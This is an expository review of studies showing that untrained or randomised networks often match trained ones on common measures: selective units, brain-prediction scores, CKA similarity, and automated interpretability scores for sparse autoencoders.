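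However, chance alone cannot explain the original figures. If no unit responded to number, only about 1% would pass the p < 0.01 test, regardless of how many images were used. The fall more likely comes from the requirement that style have no significant effect. A small effect of style goes undetected with few images, so the unit qualifies, but it becomes significant with more images, which disqualifies the unit. Many units therefore probably respond to the number of dots, or to something that varies with it, but their responses also depend on the dots' appearance. This weakens claims that either network has an abstract number sense.

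The number-selective units in untrained networks also differ from neurons. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirmed that these units exist, but most preferred numbers near one end of the range. This suggests that many of them simply respond more, or less, as the number grows. Neurons and the units in a network trained on objects represent the middle of the range better.

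A network that learns to count may not need the units that were number-sensitive before training. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, researchers disconnected the units that had kept their preferred number throughout number training. The network still reached 99.7% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 25% when they kept only those units.

### Units tuned to faces

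Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNet with random Gaussian weights (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*). They used 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each non-face category, with p < 0.001 and no correction for multiple comparisons. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) in the fifth convolutional layer met this criterion, and almost none in the first two layers did.

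Most of these units are not false positives, unlike the dead salmon's active voxels. If no unit had any preference, fewer than 22 would pass on average, because a two-sided test at 0.001 wrongly finds a preference for faces only once in 2,000 tests, and each unit has to pass against several categories. When Baek and colleagues used four new sets of face images, the units again responded more to faces than to other objects. They also responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, or to images that kept the texture of a face but not its layout.

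The tuning is real, but tuned units turn up because they are selected from a large number of random ones. Each unit computes a random function of the image, and two categories of image almost never produce the same average response. With 200 images per category, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough for p < 0.001. Among 43,264 units, some will respond that much more strongly to faces, and others to another category. In one of the random networks, Baek and colleagues counted 465 face units, 772 horn units, 107 flower units, 63 chair units and 7 hand units.

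The same was true of photographs from ImageNet, where 39 of 1,000 categories had selective units. Categories whose images clustered more tightly in the network's activations tended to have more of these units (a correlation of 0.59). The number of selective units therefore depends partly on how alike the chosen pictures are.

Baek and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect faces, and it did about as well with the 465 selected face units as with the whole layer. The network's weights were untrained, but the researchers had used 1,200 labelled images to choose those units, so the information about which units signal a face came from the labels.

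They suggest that random wiring may be enough to start a primitive selectivity, which experience then refines, and they note that convolution is biologically implausible. Training AlexNet on images that included the study's faces left fewer face units, but those that remained were more selective. Training on images with few faces made the face units less selective.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* used a stricter threshold for selectivity, a *t* value above 7 (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²), and checked the selected units on separate images. It found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in trained networks but not in untrained ones. Strong selectivity therefore seems to need training, although weak selectivity can come from the architecture and the choice of images.

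### Predicting brain activity from untrained language models

For language, researchers mostly fit a linear regression from a model's activations to recordings of people who read or heard the same text in a scanner, then test it on recordings left out of the fit. The accuracy of its predictions is often called a brain score. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL scored best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings.

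*Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activations of untrained models were still about half as brain-like as those of the trained versions. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself may favour brain-like computation.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data, mainly fMRI recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time, and found a simpler explanation for the match. They described each sentence only by its number of words and its position in the passage. In the two experiments, these features accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. Adding the network's activations did not significantly improve the prediction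 for any voxel after correction for multiple comparisons.

An untrained GPT2-XL encodes sentence length and position because of how the model is built. Its nonlinear function, GELU, gives outputs with a positive mean, as ReLU does, so every token's vector shifts in the same direction. When researchers add up the vectors in a sentence, the total shift grows with the number of tokens. The model also adds a vector for each position in the text. These vectors are random in an untrained network but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position get similar activations.

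Sentence length and position could still matter to the brain. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), a larger follow-up that first appeared as a preprint in 2025, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues point out that position may correlate with linguistic content, for example when passages follow a common plan. But a network can encode either feature without processing language.

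### Train-test splits that leak

Schrimpf and colleagues also divided their data in a way that favours models with no knowledge of language. They assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can predict a test sentence's recording even if the activations only identify which training sentences were nearby.

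Hadidi and colleagues built a model that does only this. It gives similar vectors to sentences close together in a passage and perpendicular vectors to sentences from different passages, without using any of the words in them. With shuffled splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as trained GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, its score was zero by construction, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero. In a review of the preprint published in *Open reviews* (2025), a researcher also calls shuffled splits a methodological misstep for data of this kind.

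When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted in every dataset. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word no longer had reliably higher brain scores, so another of the 2021 findings also failed to hold up. Hadidi and colleagues limit these conclusions to the three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one shuffled its splits.

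### A shallow untrained attention network

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for the components responsible for the untrained models' scores. From each model they selected the 4,096 units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of non-words, the same comparison neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. A single token's vector had a score near zero. Combining the vectors of all the tokens through attention raised the score considerably, and averaging them raised it almost as much. Their final network, SUMA, applies one random attention layer twice, with normalisation. The table gives its scores, which are based on correlations between predicted and recorded brain activity.

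| Recordings | GPT2-XL, trained | GPT2-XL, untrained | LLaMA-2-7B, trained | LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | SUMA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (Pereira) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Spoken stories (Blank) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Sentences word by word (Fedorenko) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Separate sentences (Tuckute) | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
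| Book chapter (Wehbe) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the human language system may work like an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder. They repeated the test with sentence length and position, which predicted only a small part of what their models predicted.

Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled splits, which may explain the disagreement. An average over the preceding text identifies a passage in a way that length and position do not, because it changes slowly from one sentence to the next and differs between passages. Mixing tokens would then raise the score by revealing which recordings were neighbours. The table fits this explanation. SUMA beats the trained models on continuous text, with its largest lead on the stories. Feghhi and colleagues found that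 trained GPT2-XL predicts no better than chance on these stories once whole stories are held out. On separate sentences, which have no neighbouring text to leak, both trained models score far above SUMA.

### Similarity between two networks

Researchers also compare networks with each other, and here too a high score may have little to do with learning. A common index is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one computes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the mean activation. If *K* and *L* are the resulting tables for the two networks,

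CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

which is 1 if the tables are proportional. Two wide untrained networks with the same architecture score close to 1 on the same inputs, because, as the theory of random features implies, a wide random layer gives nearly the same table whichever weights it drew.

CKA can be high even for unrelated activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the number of units *d* relative to the number of inputs *n*. For independent Gaussian activations, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), or 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. In high dimensions, every input is far more similar to itself than to any other, so the two tables of similarities between inputs agree along the diagonal. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions,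 which lowers the baseline.

Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and more layers mean more chances of a high one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which input goes with which in one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and finding the highest score again. After 200 shuffles, say, the threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is

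max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where *s* is the original score. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for an index that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. This index has a chance level of only about 1% here, whatever the networks' width. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration,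 including the step that picks the best layers.

A shuffled pairing is a different null model from an untrained network. Shuffling destroys any relation between the two sets of activations, including the one that comes from both networks receiving the same inputs. Two untrained networks would therefore pass the calibrated test easily, so passing it does not show that training made two networks more alike.

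### How much of the match depends on training

On the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used, the untrained models' scores are poor evidence that transformers are brain-like by design, since simple facts about the text and its timing explain them. Training does add something, because Feghhi and colleagues found that trained GPT2-XL explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in held-out recordings from the two reading experiments, while sentence length and position explained 1.3% and 3.1%. Most of what GPT2-XL explained overlapped with those two features and fixed word vectors, which leaves a small part for the way the model combines words.

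Other studies also find a closer match after training. In *Topoformer* (2025), a trained variant of BERT aligned significantly with the brain's language network, while the untrained version's match varied between participants and was not significant. But a match that depends on training does not have to come from shared computation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither how surprising the words were nor how much the model compressed its activations explained which layers predicted best, so the match may largely reflect word meanings that the models have learned and people know.

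## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a researcher to choose a property in advance. A language model describes the SAE's latents afterwards, and a description is accurate if it predicts where its latent is active. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got descriptions that were often about as accurate as those for trained transformers. Accurate descriptions are therefore not enough to show that a network learned the concepts they name.

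### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

For an activation vector *x*, the SAE computes

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias *b*, multiplies by the matrix *W*_enc to get one number per latent, and keeps only the *k* largest of these, setting the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in activation space, and the rebuilt vector *x̂* is a weighted sum of *k* such directions plus the bias. For example, if *k* is 2 and only latents 7 and 40 are active, with values 3 and 1.5, then *x̂* is 3 times direction 7 plus 1.5 times direction 40 plus *b*. Training adjusts both matrices and the bias to reduce the squared error

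*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

This version is called a TopK SAE, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes it in full. Earlier SAEs used ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty, λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|, to keep most latents at zero. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, and only indirectly controls how many are active.

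The loss doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with *x*. The SAE can therefore reach a low loss whenever the activations are close to sums of a few directions from a large set, whether or not those directions came from training the transformer. The SAE is also a large model. Pythia-6.9b, the largest transformer that Heap and colleagues used, has 4,096 activations at each position. With 64 latents for each activation, an SAE for one layer has 262,144 latents and over two billion trained weights.

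### How a language model scores a description

A quarter of a million latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers automate the work. Heap and colleagues based their pipeline on the one that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of text through the network and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. Finally, they scored the description by having a language model use it to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages.

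The scorer can do this in two ways. In the detection task, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing task, some tokens in the passage are marked, and it predicts whether the marks are in the right place. For example, one latent in their examples has a description that begins "Third-person singular feminine pronouns". In detection, the scorer should classify this latent as active in "I spoke with her". In fuzzing, it should accept a mark on "her" and reject one on "spoke".

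Simulation, an older method, has a model predict the latent's strength at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues estimated that it costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. They also compared each score with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

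A weakness of fuzzing that matters for random networks is that a description can score highly by naming the right token, even if it misses the context in which the latent responds to that token. The scorer only has to check whether the marks fall on the token.

Heap and colleagues summarise the scorer's answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct examples the scorer accepts against the share of incorrect ones it accepts, as its threshold for accepting an example changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scorer rates two correctly marked passages 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrongly marked passages 0.7 and 0.2, the correctly marked passage has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs,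 and the AUROC is 0.75.

Researchers often treat high scores as a sign of success. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on trained models, and concludes that most of the descriptions are faithful. But there is no fixed standard for a good score, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the pipeline. A random network is therefore a useful baseline only if it goes through the same pipeline as the trained one.

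### The experiment on Pythia models

Heap and colleagues compared each of five trained Pythia models (70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) with four null models: the step-0 network, a fully re-randomised network, a re-randomised network that kept the trained embeddings and unembedding, and the control with fresh noise for each token's embedding.

They trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and had 32 latents active at a time. They then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test descriptions of them, and mostly reported fuzzing scores.

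### Where the scores overlap

In Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model and its three random versions overlapped at the layers tested, while the noise control stayed near chance. An appendix to the study lists scores for 16 randomly sampled latents per version. Their average AUROC is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised models, 0.84 for the step-0 model and 0.49 for the control.

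The control rules out the simple explanation that the scorer gives every description a high score. When the input carried no information about the text, the explainer produced vague lists of prepositions, articles and nouns, which had no predictive value. The descriptions for the random transformers did predict where the latents were active.

Heap and colleagues report that random versions of Pythia-70m had relatively low scores, but that the gap between trained and random models was narrower at larger sizes, and by 410 million parameters the scores no longer distinguished the two. They suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The sizes of the SAEs are consistent with this. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAE for a layer of Pythia-70m has 32,768 latents, too few to give every token its own, while the SAE for Pythia-6.9b has more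 than five latents per token.

The overlap did not depend much on how they trained the SAEs. It remained when they used a billion tokens for the 70- and 410-million-parameter models, and when they varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128 in the 160-million-parameter model. On Pythia-1b, they also trained deliberately poor SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their descriptions scored about as well as those from the full-size SAEs. In this test, average scores did not reveal that the SAEs were poor, although Paulo and colleagues had suggested they could.

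Some latents also score highly with descriptions that don't seem to match their listed passages. For one latent in a re-randomised Pythia-6.9b, the active token in every listed passage is the fragment "cou", as in "couple". Its description is about polite expressions of gratitude, yet its AUROC is 0.946. In the trained model, a latent active on "Kre" has a description about words starting with "Re" and an AUROC of 0.961. The explainer may have received different passages from the ones listed. Or the scorer, which judges several passages at once in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, may accept the marks because they repeatedly fall on the same token, regardless of the description. If so, fuzzing would favour latents that respond to a single token even more strongly.

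### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Researchers also judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations. Two common measures are explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations, and the cosine similarity between *x* and *x̂*. SAEs for the random transformers scored closer on both to SAEs for the trained one than to SAEs for the noise control, which often scored far worse. Activations from a random transformer are therefore about as easy to break into a few directions as those from a trained one.

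A third measure, loss recovered, does depend on what the network does with its activations. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network finish its prediction, and compute

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original),

where *L*_original is the network's normal prediction loss, *L*_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and *L*_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported a value of 79% for the main SAE in their study of a one-layer transformer. Using the reconstruction cost the network 21% of what it would have lost without the layer.

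The fraction of loss recovered makes sense only if the network predicts well to begin with. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3, which rises to 4 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 11 with zeros. The SAE has recovered 7/8 of the loss, or 88%. A random model does no better than guessing among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8. If its normal loss is 11.0 and zeroing the layer gives 10.8, an SAE that brings the loss to 10.9 scores 50%, and one that brings it to 11.1 scores 150%, although its loss is worse. The ratio is meaningless here because its denominator, the loss with zeros minus the normal loss, is close to zero and may be negative. Heap and colleagues therefore treat this measure as meaningful only for the trained model.

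The standard measure most closely tied to the network's computation has no valid baseline in a random transformer, so the comparison has to rely on standard measures that depend only on the activations and the text.

### Latents that respond to one token

Heap and colleagues had expected the latents themselves to differ, with simple ones in random transformers and more abstract ones in trained transformers. As a rough measure, they asked how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the passages where the latent was most active, added up its activation on each distinct token *t*, and divided by the total to get a share *p*ₜ. The entropy of these shares is

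*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ.

A latent that activates only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, because that token's share of its activation is 1. A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one with its activation spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so the random models' latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Each table cell is the average of the appendix values for eight Pythia-6.9b latents. The entropies are on Heap and colleagues' own scale, so only comparisons between them are informative.

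| Version of Pythia-6.9b | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

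With so few latents, each AUROC is uncertain by up to about 0.05, so the smaller differences mean little. The entropy difference in the later layers is much too large to be due to chance. The trained model also seems to have somewhat lower AUROCs than the random models in the later layers. If that holds for more latents, ranking networks by AUROC would put the random ones ahead in the layers where the trained one has the most varied latents.

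Some latents in random models score highly while responding to only a single word or symbol. In one re-randomised model, a latent in layer 24 responds only to "vegetables" and scores 0.960. In another, a latent in layer 28 responds only to the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.000. Both are late in a 32-layer network, but a list of tokens would describe them completely. Other latents in random models respond to a few unrelated words, such as "audio" and "laid".

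In layer 20 of the trained model, by contrast, one latent responds to parts of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, with an entropy of 0.639 and an AUROC of 0.900. Another, in layer 16, responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in European addresses, with an entropy of 0.414 and an AUROC of 0.957. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against AUROC for all the sampled latents and found this combination of high entropy and high AUROC only in the trained model. In the random models, descriptions got worse as entropy rose. The control had high entropy and low scores throughout.

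Entropy therefore separates networks that the scores alone do not, but Heap and colleagues note that it doesn't measure abstraction. The noise control has high entropy because its latents respond to an arbitrary mix of tokens. Latents with low entropy can also reflect learning. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematics. These latents have an entropy near 0, but their activation depends on the surrounding words. A better measure would have to test whether a latent distinguishes between occurrences of the same token.

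### Why activations in a random network look sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the input is already a sparse combination of features, and a random network preserves this. Write the input as *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions of the features and *z* is a long vector with only a few non-zero entries. A layer with random weights *W* then produces

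*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*.

The output still contains the same *z*, but the directions are now the columns of *WD* instead of *D*. Random projections roughly preserve angles, so directions that were far apart mostly stay far apart. An SAE that could recover *z* from the input can therefore usually recover it from the output too.

In a language model, the simplest *z* has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. The matrix *D* is then the embedding table. The embeddings don't have to be trained, as long as each token always gets the same vector. The residual stream carries this vector through every block, so an SAE in a late layer can still find a direction for "vegetables". The equation is exact only for a linear layer, and the nonlinear parts of the network disturb it to some extent.

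The second explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their input. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active in each example. They first checked that an SAE could find the true features in the data. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature and the closest decoder direction, and the average was nearly 1 for a suitable sparsity penalty.

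They then passed the data through a random two-layer network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units. As a control, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the data. They no longer knew the true features after the data passed through the network, so they measured how much variance an SAE could explain at a given sparsity.

The artificial data were much easier to rebuild from a few latents than the noise before passing through the random network, but only slightly easier afterwards. The network made its outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues repeated the test on real embeddings, using GloVe word vectors and Pythia's embedding tables. The GloVe vectors were easier to rebuild than matching Gaussian noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random network made them easier to rebuild.

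Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two explanations accounts for their results in transformers, but each probably explains a different part. Extra sparsity could explain why SAEs reconstruct random activations so well, but it can't explain why a language model can describe the latents. A description works only if the latent has a stable link to the text, and sparse activations computed from pure noise have none. Under the first explanation, the token's embedding provides that link. This explanation also predicts latents that respond to single tokens, as most latents in the random transformers did.

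The noise control does not test the second explanation. Heap and colleagues expected Gaussian activations to become sparser as they passed through successive layers, but the control's reconstruction errors tended to rise with depth. Because the control's blocks had trained weights, this result is only weak evidence about random blocks. A random transformer with fresh noise for each token would be a more direct test.

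They also raise the possibility that SAEs describe random transformers correctly. A network that preserves the identity of its tokens is doing a very simple computation, and an SAE that finds a latent for each token describes that computation accurately. On this view, the error is to treat a good description of the activations as evidence of learning.

### The earlier test on a one-layer transformer

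Bricken and colleagues tried the same kind of control in 2023. They trained SAEs on the 512 ReLU units of a one-block transformer. For the control, they shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the exact distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. According to Heap and colleagues, the auto-interpretability scores distinguished random from trained one-layer transformers. This is only partly right, because Bricken and colleagues used several kinds of score and the results differed.

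Their main automated score was a form of simulation. The language model Claude 2 described each latent from up to 49 examples, then predicted its strength on 60 others. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real values. The median score was higher for the randomised transformer's latents than for the trained one's.

To find the reason, they split the latents into two groups, labelling a latent "single token" if the same token was the most active one in all 20 of its strongest examples. The randomised transformer had more of these, such as latents for "span", "file" and the full stop, and its single-token latents responded to their token more consistently, even when weakly active. Because their activations are trivial to predict, these latents raised the median score. Among the remaining latents, the trained transformer scored higher, and the randomised one scored about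 as poorly as individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

Two other scores favoured the trained transformer. In one, Claude read a latent's description and judged which tokens the latent should make more likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained transformer and 0.50, or chance, for the randomised one. Bricken and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the weights that turn a latent into a prediction were shuffled. The score still measures whether a latent's effect on the output matches its description, which the activations alone do not show.

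The other was a human rating out of 14 points. Up to three points depended on the latent's effect on the output, where the randomised latents scored zero, so part of the difference came from the design of the scale. But the researchers also reported that they could make little sense of the randomised latents that responded to more than one token. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens does alone.

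The two studies mostly agree. In both, a random transformer yields many single-token latents with high automated scores, while the trained one has more complicated latents that don't show up in an average score. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in models with billions of parameters, using a newer scoring method and several kinds of randomisation. The older study is more informative in one respect, because it tested how the latents affect the network's output as well as what activates them.

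### How the claim changed between versions

Heap and colleagues first released their study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They concluded that SAE latents from random and trained transformers were "approximately equally interpretable" by automated scores. The ICLR 2026 version, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, shifts the emphasis from SAEs to what the scores can show. Its abstract limits the similarity to "many settings".

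The new title fits the evidence better but is still a little broad, since the scores partly distinguished the smallest models and token entropy distinguished the larger ones. Heap and colleagues now say that some latents from trained models clearly come from learned computation. They recommend that researchers routinely run a randomised baseline and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

The results weaken any argument that infers from a high average score alone that an SAE has found a network's learned concepts. They weaken claims about particular latents much less when researchers have other evidence for them. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found latents for Arabic text and for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Setting such a latent to zero made the network less likely to predict that kind of text, and setting it to a high value made the network produce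 it.

The outcome may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because a rare word often stands for a specific concept, so even a latent for a single token looks meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single input token identifies it.

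## Sparse autoencoders whose own directions are random

Heap and colleagues randomised the transformer and trained the SAE as usual. A different control keeps the trained transformer and makes part of the SAE random. If such an SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score doesn't show that training the SAE uncovered the transformer's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, then ran this control on two language models.

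### Recovering known features

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so in principle it could recover every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

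When some features were much more common than others, three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. TopK recovered 43%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that when all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

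A recovery rate of 7% is low but far above chance. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine above 0.8 less than once in a trillion tries, so 3,200 random latents would almost certainly recover nothing.

Explaining 71% of the variance doesn't require learned directions. Among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If that part is subtracted and the search is repeated on the remainder, for 20 rounds in total, 0.88²⁰ or about 8% of the squared length is left. A random dictionary could explain around 90% of the variance if the directions were chosen one at a time like this. An SAE's encoder has to choose them all in one step, so it does worse.

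The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on *k*, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs. Training settings may explain part of this difference, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that these settings strongly affect the performance and stability of SAEs.

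### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304 activations. There were three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions kept their random starting values and the encoder learned as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determined how strongly each latent responded to an input, and the decoder learned as usual.
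- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learned as usual.

They used three main scores besides reconstruction, including interpretability and sparse probing. They measured interpretability with the detection task, using 100 passages for each latent. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other examples, and measured how well a classifier did using only that latent.

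The third score, causal editing, comes from the RAVEL benchmark. For example, researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

The study's abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show.

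| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

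The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but scores 13 points lower on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing, but its editing score of 0.55 is barely better than doing nothing. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, because it would preserve every fact and change none. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing is also not entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

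At the other two layers, the editing results provide little information because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Across all three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't establish that the SAEs were equally good.

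Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much these scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE. For one Gemma SAE, a difference between two single evaluations was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 on single-latent probing or 0.016 on interpretability. A gap of 0.03 could therefore be noise on probing but is probably real on interpretability, where the trained SAE scored slightly higher.

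### What the encoder can still learn

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines had a trained encoder, with about 170 million weights in the Gemma SAEs. Their latents can therefore respond to learned patterns even though their decoder directions are random or nearly random.

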